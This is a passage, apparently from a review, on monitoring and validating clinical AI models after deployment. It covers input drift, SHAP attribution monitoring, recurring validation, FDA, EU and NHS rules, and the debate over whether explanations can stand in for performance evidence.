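Outcomes often arrive late. Checking a model that predicts death within two weeks takes at least two weeks of follow-up, and checking Mirai's five-year cancer risks takes five years. Some outcomes are never confirmed. A woman with a normal mammogram does not usually have a biopsy, so a cancer that both the model and the radiologist missed may be found years later or not at all.

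*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that hospitals cannot measure a model's sensitivity and specificity in real time. It suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report instead. This is quick, but a radiologist who saw the output first may have repeated the model's mistakes, and the comparison would then count them as correct.

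Staff who respond to a good alert can also prevent the event it predicted. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will need intensive care if nobody intervenes, and an alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat the flagged patients early, which prevents some of the 80 from needing intensive care.

| | Nobody acts on the alert | Treatment prevents half of the 80 | Treatment prevents three-quarters |
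|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who need intensive care | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who need it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The model is the same in all three columns, but it looks worse the more patients it helps. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would learn that flagged patients are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma is protective. Visible alerts can also make a model look better than it is, as in the sepsis studies.

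A hospital could separate these effects by withholding the alert from a random group of patients, but if the alert works, those patients lose its benefit. *From bedside to bench* recommends repeating validation as patients and care change, but acknowledges that validation is harder once a tool is in use.

### Three signals to watch

| Signal | Delay | Data needed | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
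| Changes in the inputs | Days to weeks | Inputs only | A new mix of patients that the model handles well |
| Changes in feature attributions | Days to weeks | Inputs and access to the model | A new mix of patients, or a different SHAP method or reference group |
| Changes in measured performance | The wait for outcomes, plus the time to collect enough cases | Outputs and confirmed outcomes | Chance, successful treatment, or a new way of recording the outcome |

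Clalit, a large Israeli health care organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospitalisation. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the monitoring system detected in mid-2023 that results for lactate dehydrogenase, a common blood test, had shifted. A new test kit, introduced in March, had caused the change. The team simulated leaving the shift uncorrected and found that after 18 months, the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and those of about 1% by more than one percentage point. The shift was real, but it would have changed most patients' scores very little. The same shift in a more important input could have done serious harm.

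Inputs can also drift so constantly that an alarm gives little guidance. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, from 2016 and 2017, and ran it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. They measured drift with the population stability index, which compares how often each value of an input occurs in two periods. By convention, an index above 0.25 is a large change. For example, a yes-or-no input that rises from 10% of patients to 30% has an index of 0.27. The index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that level would have sounded almost continuously.

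| | Original model, 2016–17 | Original model, 2018–23 | Retrained every six months, 2018–23 | Retrained every three months, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average calibration error (points) | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average error in beds needed per day | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The original model's average AUC was higher in the later years than at the start, but its calibration became much worse. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed this decline, which mattered to the staff planning its beds. Retraining helped, though retraining every three months was no better than every six. The error in the number of beds also grew over time in the retrained models.

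Changes in the model's outputs are another early sign, and they can be detected without knowing patients' outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. The team's software compares the model's outputs for earlier and later patients. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, but it detected shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After those changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

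Detecting a shift also depends on the period compared. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift for the Covid-19 pandemic, but a rolling 14-day window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection also depends heavily on the number of images.

An input alarm is therefore a reason to check the model, but retraining it straight away may waste money. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) makes this point and instead proposes testing for changes in the model's error, which requires outcome data, and then tracing those changes to particular inputs.

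### Attributions and accuracy can change separately

SHAP might seem a better signal than the inputs because it gives more weight to the inputs that the model relies on. An invented model shows what it can miss:

risk = 0.05 + 0.20 × fever + 0.20 × high lactate

The reference patient has neither finding, so each finding has a SHAP value of 0.20 when it is present. In a group of 1,000 patients, 40% have a fever and 10% have high lactate, independently. The formula is exactly right for this group. The table compares it with two later groups.

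| | At launch | The findings trade places | Fever stops predicting sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Patients with high lactate | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Average SHAP value, fever | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average SHAP value, lactate | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Predicted cases | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Actual cases | 150 | 150 | 70 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In the middle column, the ranking of the two inputs reverses, but the formula is still right for every patient and the spread of predicted risks is the same, so an alarm based on SHAP would be false. *Explanation Shift* (2023) contains a similar example, in which a model adds two inputs whose ranges swap.

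The last column might describe a winter in which most fevers come from flu. The model still adds 0.20 for every fever, so the SHAP values do not change, but the AUC drops sharply and the model predicts more than twice as many cases as occur. No refinement of SHAP monitoring would detect this, because neither the model nor its inputs have changed. Software that estimates the AUC from the model's own predicted risks would still report 0.72, because such estimates work only while the risks are calibrated.

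### Tests of attribution monitoring

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found both kinds of mismatch in experiments on non-medical data. They distorted the inputs of several data sets and compared the average SHAP values of tree models before and after. On one synthetic data set, the AUC of a random forest fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but the five most important inputs stayed in the same order. On a survey of household spending, the AUC fell only from 0.870 to 0.866, but just two of the ten most important inputs kept their rank.

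In another experiment, they distorted age and race in a data set about criminal reoffending. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other. Age was not among the top five inputs before or after the distortion, so an analyst who looked only at those five would have seen nothing wrong.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with other signals, including a simple decision tree that imitates the model and a program for telling old data from new. Their system raises an alert if any of these signals changes. It did so in all 22 tests they list, including one in which the AUC did not change. They acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue and leave tests of false alarms to future work, so the system's value to a hospital is unknown.

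*A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* reports that SHAP values shift before accuracy falls. Its evidence comes from 1999 computer network data, divided into ten periods. The SHAP values shifted in period 3 and accuracy fell in period 5. But the researchers introduced the drift in period 5, so the earlier shift cannot have been a response to it and may have been noise.

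Some evidence comes from real hospital data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an earlier study of an emergency department model trained before Covid-19. The model's performance dropped during the pandemic, and SHAP values showed that the importance of respiratory inputs had changed. The change made clinical sense and helped explain the drop. The study is weaker evidence that SHAP values can reliably warn of a drop, because that would require knowing how often they also shift when performance is stable.

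Analysts can at least estimate how much SHAP values vary by chance. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* does this by recalculating them on many random resamples of the training data and recording how much each input's rank changes. If an input's rank often changes by three places between resamples, a change of two places from one month to the next is weak evidence of a real shift.

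### Explaining the model's errors

SHAP becomes more useful for monitoring when it explains the model's error on each patient instead of the model's output. Suppose a model predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes when it isn't given the room, and 90 minutes when it is given room 6. If the operation takes 90 minutes, including the room removes a 30-minute error, so the room gets a negative SHAP value. If the record lists the wrong room and the operation takes 150 minutes, including the room increases the error from 30 minutes to 60, so the room gets a positive value.

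Lundberg and colleagues tested this on 147,000 procedures at two hospitals. They trained a model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error showed no sign of the swap, because only a small fraction of procedures used those rooms. If the two rooms were equally busy, monitoring the inputs would not have revealed it either. But in the plot for room 6, the explanation values changed clearly from negative to positive at the swap.

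The plots also exposed two problems that nobody had planted:

- The general anaesthesia input caused a brief spike in error. A broken link in one hospital's record system had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures.
- An input for atrial fibrillation ablation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat, gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it. New catheters and changes in staffing had made the procedure faster, so the model's predictions were out of date.

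This study is the best evidence that explanations can find a decline that ordinary monitoring misses, though it was a simulation on past data. The method also requires known outcomes. A hospital learns how long an operation took on the same day, but it may wait weeks or years to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

The number of inputs is another difficulty. The model had 2,185, and testing each for a change at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 109 false alarms by chance. The ablation finding was far stronger, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but smaller faults would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms. Measuring accuracy separately for each room would have found the swap without SHAP, but only if someone had thought to do it. SHAP has the advantage of checking every input in the same way.

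### Recurring local validation

The main alternative is to repeat the validation at regular intervals. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for validating a model at every site before use and at intervals afterwards. They recommend starting with the site's past records, then running the model silently and adjusting it to local data.

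They argue that many models cannot work equally well everywhere, especially those whose inputs reflect how a hospital operates. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) supports the case for repeating validation, because measurement procedures as well as patients change over time.

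Youssef and colleagues do not estimate how much data and work repeated validation takes, but the earlier sepsis example gives an idea. A hospital with 50 admissions a day, 5% of them with sepsis, sees about 225 cases in three months. If the true sensitivity is 80%, each quarterly estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The margin for the difference between two quarters is about seven points, so the hospital could easily miss a smaller decline. For a patient group with a tenth of the cases, each estimate has a margin of about 17 points. Software can repeat most of the analysis, but someone has to confirm who had sepsis each time.

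Repeating the validation does not remove the distortion caused by treatment either, because a hospital cannot easily turn off an alert that its staff rely on. Recurring validation still has an advantage over monitoring SHAP values because it would detect the flu winter in the example.

The radiology societies suggest that hospitals record the normal range of a model's inputs when they accept the model, and re-evaluate its performance when inputs move outside that range. A change in attributions could also trigger a re-evaluation. Scheduled validations should go ahead even when neither check detects a change, because accuracy can still fall.

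### What hospitals do in practice

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* describes monitoring a clinical model's performance as common and monitoring its inputs as less common. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study from September 2026, cites many technical proposals for detecting drift but only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

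Clinicians may have little formal part in monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the model afterwards. Yesil's blog post does not name the review, so the finding is hard to check, and some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention. If the finding is right, the gap is serious, because staff can notice problems that no dashboard measures. At Michigan, nurses complained about the sepsis alerts.

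Hospitals that want to monitor their models also lack agreed rules for when to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, calls for research on which measures should trigger action and how to check calibration and patient groups when outcome data are late or scarce. For now, each hospital has to decide how large a change justifies retraining a model or switching it off.

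## What evidence do regulators and reporting standards ask for?

US guidance and the EU's AI Act treat explanations mainly as information for users, while EU medical device law and the NHS safety standards give them no specific role. None of the main rules in the US, the EU or the UK treats an explanation as proof that a model performs well. Under one US rule, however, software can fall outside medical device regulation partly because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

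### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Manufacturers usually need the FDA's authorisation before they can sell an AI model as a medical device in the US. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what their applications should contain. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that this guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months. The final version will also be a set of recommendations, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law.

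The FDA accepts that explanation tools can make a model more transparent and give users more confidence in its output, but warns that poorly designed tools "could also significantly mislead users". It asks manufacturers to test these tools with the people who will use them, so the explanations need their own evidence.

Evidence of performance has to come from validation. The FDA wants manufacturers to finalize the study plan in advance, withhold the test data from the developers, and report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment. For products that help doctors read images, the main study usually compares doctors' performance with and without the product.

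A good average result is not enough if the study is small. One method in the draft compares the lower end of the 95% confidence interval with a goal set in advance. If the goal for a sepsis alert is 75% sensitivity and the study measures 80%, the alert fails with 100 sepsis cases because the interval runs from 72% to 88%. It passes with 400 cases because the interval runs from 76% to 84%.

The FDA also describes how a manufacturer can make a model look better by leaving out difficult cases. In its example, two skin disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. If that app receives photographs of 100 melanomas, rejects 20 and recognises 72 of the other 80, its sensitivity is 90% on the photographs it accepts, but 72% if the rejected melanomas count as missed. The FDA recommends checking how many images the software rejects and repeating the analysis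 under this worst-case assumption. Heat maps of the 80 accepted photographs would not show that 20 melanomas had been left out.

The draft also covers shortcuts, which it calls "spurious learnings". For example, a model may use patients' demographic characteristics to predict disease if one group was more often ill in the training data. The risk is greater when different groups come from different hospitals, as in the Covid-19 X-ray collections. The FDA therefore recommends varied test data and separate results for each patient group. Editing some inputs and rerunning the model could catch shortcuts that these tests miss.

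In 2024 the FDA published joint principles on transparency with the Canadian and British regulators. Its 2025 draft guidance defines transparency as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design in a way that people can understand and act on, so explanations are only a small part of it. A table of sensitivity by age group contributes to transparency as much as a heat map does. The FDA adds that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

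### Monitoring and updates

The most common route to the US market is the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require these applications to include a plan for monitoring performance. It may require one for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for a high-risk device. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

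The draft suggests that a monitoring plan track performance and possible causes of decline, such as changes in patients, shifts in the inputs, missing values and changes in how staff use the device. It does not list feature attributions, though a manufacturer could add them.

These recommendations may change. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. FDA (2026) then sought comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Neither request created new requirements.

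Manufacturers can also get later updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covers in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the modifications a manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them (Knobbe Martens, a law firm). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

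A hospital may therefore be running a different model from the one it validated, even though the product is still authorised. Comparing SHAP plots from before and after an update could show whether the model now relies on different inputs, but not whether it has become more accurate.

### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four of these conditions:

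1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

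For software to meet the fourth condition and avoid regulation, the FDA recommends giving clinicians much more than a SHAP plot. They should receive the software's purpose, its inputs, a plain description of how it works, details of the data behind it and the results of validation studies. They should also learn about problems with an individual patient's record, such as missing values.

The guidance illustrates the rule with many examples, including these:

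| Software | Treatment by the FDA | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests follow-up for chronic lung disease from age and daily steps, and explains its method and limits | Not a device | Clinicians have the time and information to review it |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement of the device rules | A single score is appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
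| Predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time for review |
| Detects sepsis or stroke and alerts staff | Device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram report without disclosing its inputs or key variables | Device | Clinicians cannot review its basis |

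The image software fails the first condition, so no explanation could exempt it. The sepsis alert fails however clear its reasons are, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review them. But use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, an official added that even a prediction about the next 24 hours does not always fail the fourth condition.

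The mammogram example shows most clearly what an explanation can and cannot do. The developer has trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and provides a summary of its performance. The FDA still finds three gaps:

- Clinicians do not know which information the software takes from the patient's record.
- They cannot tell whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
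- They do not know which variables had the most influence on the recommendation.

SHAP could fill the third gap and help with the first. It could not fill the second, so clinicians still could not judge whether the results apply to their patients.

The rule is defensible for software that lists guideline-based treatments, because a doctor can check the list against the guidelines and a full regulatory review might add little. It is harder to defend for a model that has learned complicated patterns from data, because the doctor has no comparable way to check its conclusion. In the experiments, clinicians who saw explanations still followed wrong advice.

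The FDA considers the urgency of a decision partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. But the legal condition concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, and the developer does not have to show that clinicians catch its errors. The FDA notes that developers may need to test whether users can review the software's recommendations. At the FDA briefing, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show this.

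The FDA applies the same condition to software based on language models, which may qualify if it gives clinicians enough information to review its recommendations. A fluent justification should not count for much, since a model can give plausible medical reasons that leave out what actually changed its answer. References to guidelines and studies that clinicians can read would be more useful.

Software that meets all four conditions can reach a hospital without FDA review of its accuracy. The hospital then has to obtain the validation evidence itself.

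### What cleared imaging products explain

Many products that the FDA clears come with no explanation of their predictions. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) searched the public summaries of 104 imaging products cleared between January 2016 and October 2023 for any output that might help a clinician understand a prediction. The most common result was none.

By far the most common explanation was a location, such as a box or heat map on the image. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round", and five gave measurements. One showed similar reference images, and none showed counterfactual images.

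So many products lacked explanations partly because about 59% were triage tools, which flag urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Under the FDA's rules for this category, these tools do not mark findings on the image, and the main study required for clearance tests the model's performance on its own. The FDA has therefore accepted many products on performance evidence without an explanation.

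McNamara and colleagues defined explanation broadly enough to include a box around a suspected tumour, although the box may just be part of the model's finding. They did not test whether any of the explanations were faithful or helped clinicians. Their survey ends in 2023, so it does not cover newer products.

### The European Union

In the EU, the main rules on evidence of performance are in the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. Manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date for as long as the device is in use. EU guidance on medical software divides this evaluation into three parts. The manufacturer must show that the type of output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes its inputs accurately and reliably, and that it produces clinically relevant results in the intended patients. The regulation does not separately require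 manufacturers to explain a model's individual outputs. A manufacturer could include heat maps in its file, but they would not replace any of the three parts.

The AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Three of its articles separate explanation from performance:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output.
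- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output, for example with interpretation tools, and must be able to override it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

A hospital could therefore receive a model that has excellent explanation features but fails Article 15. The experiments with clinicians give reason to doubt Article 14's assumption that people can oversee a model effectively.

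Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a limited right to an explanation. It covers certain decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of a high-risk system. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, but does not necessarily have to provide a SHAP plot. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices.

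The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rules did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

### The NHS standards and a proposal to extend them

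Two clinical safety standards cover health software in the NHS in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that introduce the software. Both standards require a hazard log, which records possible harms and the measures against them, and a clinical safety case, which argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. They also require monitoring to continue once the software is in use. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) points out that the standards were written for conventional software and do not define how to show that an AI model is interpretable.

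Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanation outputs to the documents that the standards already require. This is one person's proposal, not NHS policy. It would count the following as evidence:

| Stage | Document | Evidence from explanation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Hazard log | SHAP summaries that reveal bias or reliance on unexpected inputs |
| Validation | Clinical risk management file | Explanations of individual cases that match clinical expectations, and checks with altered inputs |
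| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Heat maps or written reasons that clinicians have reviewed |
| Controlling risks | Clinical safety case | A summary of the findings and the remaining risks |
| Monitoring | Surveillance plan and reports | Changes in explanations over time |

For example, SHAP shows that a simulated sepsis model gives a lot of weight to age and white blood cell count but little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records a possible hazard, that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers then add data and retrain the model. New SHAP plots look more balanced, and explanations of individual cases match what clinicians expect. The team adds both to the safety case as validation evidence.

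A suspicious SHAP plot is a good reason for the first step, adding an entry to the hazard log (a list of things that might go wrong). The later step is much weaker because the example does not report whether the retrained model missed fewer patients. To close the hazard, the team would need to compare sensitivity before and after retraining, especially in patients with unusual symptoms.

Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and says they should complement tests of performance, bias and safety. But the paper also describes them as core safety evidence rather than supplementary material. If the NHS adopted the proposal, it would need to decide which role explanations should have. Otherwise, a safety officer might accept a plausible explanation plot where the safety case needs a measured result.

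The monitoring stage would need outcome data too, because accuracy can fall while SHAP values stay the same.

### Reporting checklists

Reporting checklists specify what a published study should include. They do not set a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow one fully and still show that a model performs poorly. Four of these checklists cover different kinds of research on clinical AI.

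TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is for studies that develop or validate prediction models. Researchers should explain how they measured performance, including calibration where relevant, and report the results with confidence intervals, overall and for important patient groups. They should also describe the model in enough detail for others to use and evaluate it. None of the checklist's 27 main items is specifically about explanation tools, so a study could omit SHAP and still comply.

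STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare a model's output with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, and report measures such as sensitivity and specificity. A heat map cannot serve as the reference standard because it comes from the model under test.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist for early studies in which clinicians use a model with real patients. Researchers should describe what users saw (including any explanation the model displayed), how often users agreed with the model, and why they departed from its recommendations. The checklist also covers errors and patient safety, so readers can judge whether problems arose from the model or from the way people used it.

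Under CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials, researchers should report the model's version, the form of its output and how that output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse the model's errors or explain why they did not. A trial of a model with heat maps should therefore describe the heat maps as part of what clinicians received, but its main result is still the difference in outcomes between the groups.

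The FDA lists CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI as resources for manufacturers planning clinical studies, but does not require them. A hospital can use the checklists to find gaps in a vendor's evidence. If a validation report gives an AUC and several SHAP plots but no calibration results, the hospital can cite TRIPOD+AI when asking for them.

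## When is a quick explanation check enough, and when must validation follow?

A hospital that doubts a model already in use must decide how much to rely on an explanation check. Researchers disagree about this, but less than the titles of their papers suggest.

### The dispute over explanation and validation

In a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known argument against relying on explanations. Gerdes quotes them as saying that hospitals should treat AI models as black boxes and justify their use by "reliable and experimentally confirmed performance". They do not want doctors to rely on an explanation when deciding about an individual patient, because an account of how a model reached its output is not a reason to believe it.

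Ghassemi also worries about overconfidence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi described experiments with medical advice. Experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but they were as likely as non-experts to base their decision on it. Ghassemi also cited a study in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a model that showed its formula than from a black box. Ghassemi thinks doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of gaps in its training data.

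Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), object to making explanations a legal requirement. They describe the typical explanation tool as a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so the imitation must be imperfect, and its explanation may not match how the model reached its output. A user who accepts that explanation gains only "ersatz understanding". Babic and colleagues also fear that a requirement would keep accurate models off the market because they are hard to imitate. They point out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the approval process. They therefore want regulators to put more emphasis on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. But for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine,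 they would accept a less accurate model that people can understand.

This criticism applies to some tools more than others. LIME does imitate the model, but an input-editing test runs the model itself and records its outputs. Babic and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which users could request a model's outputs for different versions of the input.

DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for using a model in patient care, because external tests can miss shortcuts. This is a good argument for adding an explanation check to validation, but not for replacing validation with one. They also call for "principled external validation".

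Others want both explanation and validation because of what doctors owe their patients. Gerdes discusses a case in which a well-validated but opaque model recommends a double mastectomy for a woman. If her doctor cannot tell her why, she cannot give informed consent. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) describes a clinician whose patient looks stable but has a predicted sepsis risk of 73%. The clinician's decision to act depends on whether the model has picked up a subtle change in vital signs or a quirk of its training data.

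*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) adds that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with the model's output alone. Other experiments found no such benefit, and the paper accepts that explanations may not reliably reveal shortcuts. It also calls for detailed monitoring of performance after a model goes on sale.

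The argument from informed consent is the hardest for sceptics to answer, because a patient cannot learn from an accuracy figure why a model recommended surgery for her. But the argument holds only if the explanation is faithful, since a patient who agrees to an operation on the basis of invented reasons has not given informed consent.

### Agreement on audits

All these researchers accept using explanations to look for faults. Ghassemi recommended in a talk that they be used to audit and monitor models, and Babic and colleagues consider them useful for generating testable hypotheses. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (2026) calls "debugging and sanity checking" the most defensible role for explanations.

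Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner also helped write a guide to such audits, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). The guide counts a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because the same process is likely to cause mistakes later. Comparing outputs with outcomes would record that output as a success, so finding such errors takes another method, and an explanation tool is one candidate.

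*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. On 400 images from an Adelaide hospital, the model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. A radiologist then examined every error the model made on those images, using Grad-CAM heat maps as an aid. The evaluation found, among other things, that the model made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The team could identify the errors only because it already knew which patients had fractures.

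The sceptics therefore do not object to a hospital running SHAP on a model it suspects is faulty. The dispute matters most when the check finds no problem and someone wants to treat this as evidence that the model is sound.

### The check as a diagnostic test

Like a medical test, an explanation check misses some faulty models and flags some sound ones. The rates in this example are assumptions. Of all models, 20% have a serious shortcut, and the check flags half of those and 20% of the rest. The analyst then runs an input-editing test on each flagged model, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

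| Result | Models with a serious shortcut | Models without one | Probability of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Check finds nothing | 100 | 640 | 14% |
| Check raises a flag | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| Flag, and the editing test confirms it | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Flag, but the editing test does not confirm it | 10 | 152 | 6% |

A flag raises the probability that the model is faulty from 20% to 100 / (100 + 160), or 38%, so most flagged models are still sound. A clean result lowers the probability only to 14%, because half of the faulty models pass. For a clean result to lower it below 5% with the same rate of false alarms, the check would have to flag at least 84% of faulty models.

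The editing test is far more informative and takes little longer. But when the explanation check finds nothing suspicious, the editing test cannot confirm that result, because the analyst has no suspected feature to edit.

The 92% figure also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. Suppose a heat map highlights a harmless metal marker because it is bright. Painting over the marker leaves an unnatural patch that might also change the output, and both checks would then wrongly point to the marker. If the editing test wrongly confirmed 20% of the sound models flagged by the first check, instead of 5%, the probability would fall to 90 / (90 + 32), or 74%. Making control edits of the same size elsewhere in the image reduces this risk.

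Analysts can also test the explanation tool before they rely on it. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends testing whether removing the inputs that the tool ranks highest changes the prediction substantially, and whether nearly identical patients get similar explanations. A tool that fails either test probably does worse than the assumed rates. The paper presents these tests as preparation for clinical evaluation, which they do not replace.

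The calculation covers only shortcuts. All 800 models without one could still be badly calibrated or miss too many patients.

### A hundred heat maps

Many published checks are too informal for even this kind of calculation. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review from 2026, found that many studies interpret a few illustrative explanations without any statistical analysis. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PulmoX-Net*, did better. They trained a network to sort chest X-rays into nine categories, and a clinician review then assessed 100 of its Grad-CAM heat maps:

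- 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest.
- 95% matched the expected site of the abnormality at least partly.
- The average score for clinical plausibility was 4.39 out of 5.
- 9% showed visible attention to artefacts, meaning features of the image that have nothing to do with the patient's body.

The "at least partly" criterion is easy to meet. The first and last figures add up to 102%, so at least two heat maps that counted as focusing on the chest also highlighted an artefact.

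The 9% is a good reason to investigate. If the 100 images were a random sample of those the model classified correctly, the true share among such images is probably between 5% and 16%. The review does not show that the artefacts changed any prediction, so the next step would be to remove them and run the model again.

All 100 heat maps came from correctly classified images, so the review covered none of the model's 145 errors on the 1,347 test images. If 9% of the 1,202 correctly classified images involved an artefact, that would be about 108 images. The share for the whole test set could then be anywhere from 8%, if none of the errors involved an artefact, to 19%, if all of them did.

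Selecting only correct images also hides whether artefacts cause mistakes. If 9% of the errors showed attention to artefacts, the same rate as among correct images, artefacts would probably not be the explanation, but if half did, artefacts would be the leading candidate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined their model's errors to find patterns in how it failed.

Reviewing only errors would also be a mistake, because a shortcut often leads to the right answer on images from the same collection. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, some of the nine correct predictions with artefacts might count as errors. An analyst should therefore draw random samples of both correct and incorrect predictions and report them separately, which requires knowing the correct diagnoses.

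Wu and colleagues used a single public collection that does not identify patients, so images of the same person may appear in both the training and the test data. They had no images from another source, and they say external validation must come before any clinical use.

### What thirty clean heat maps can rule out

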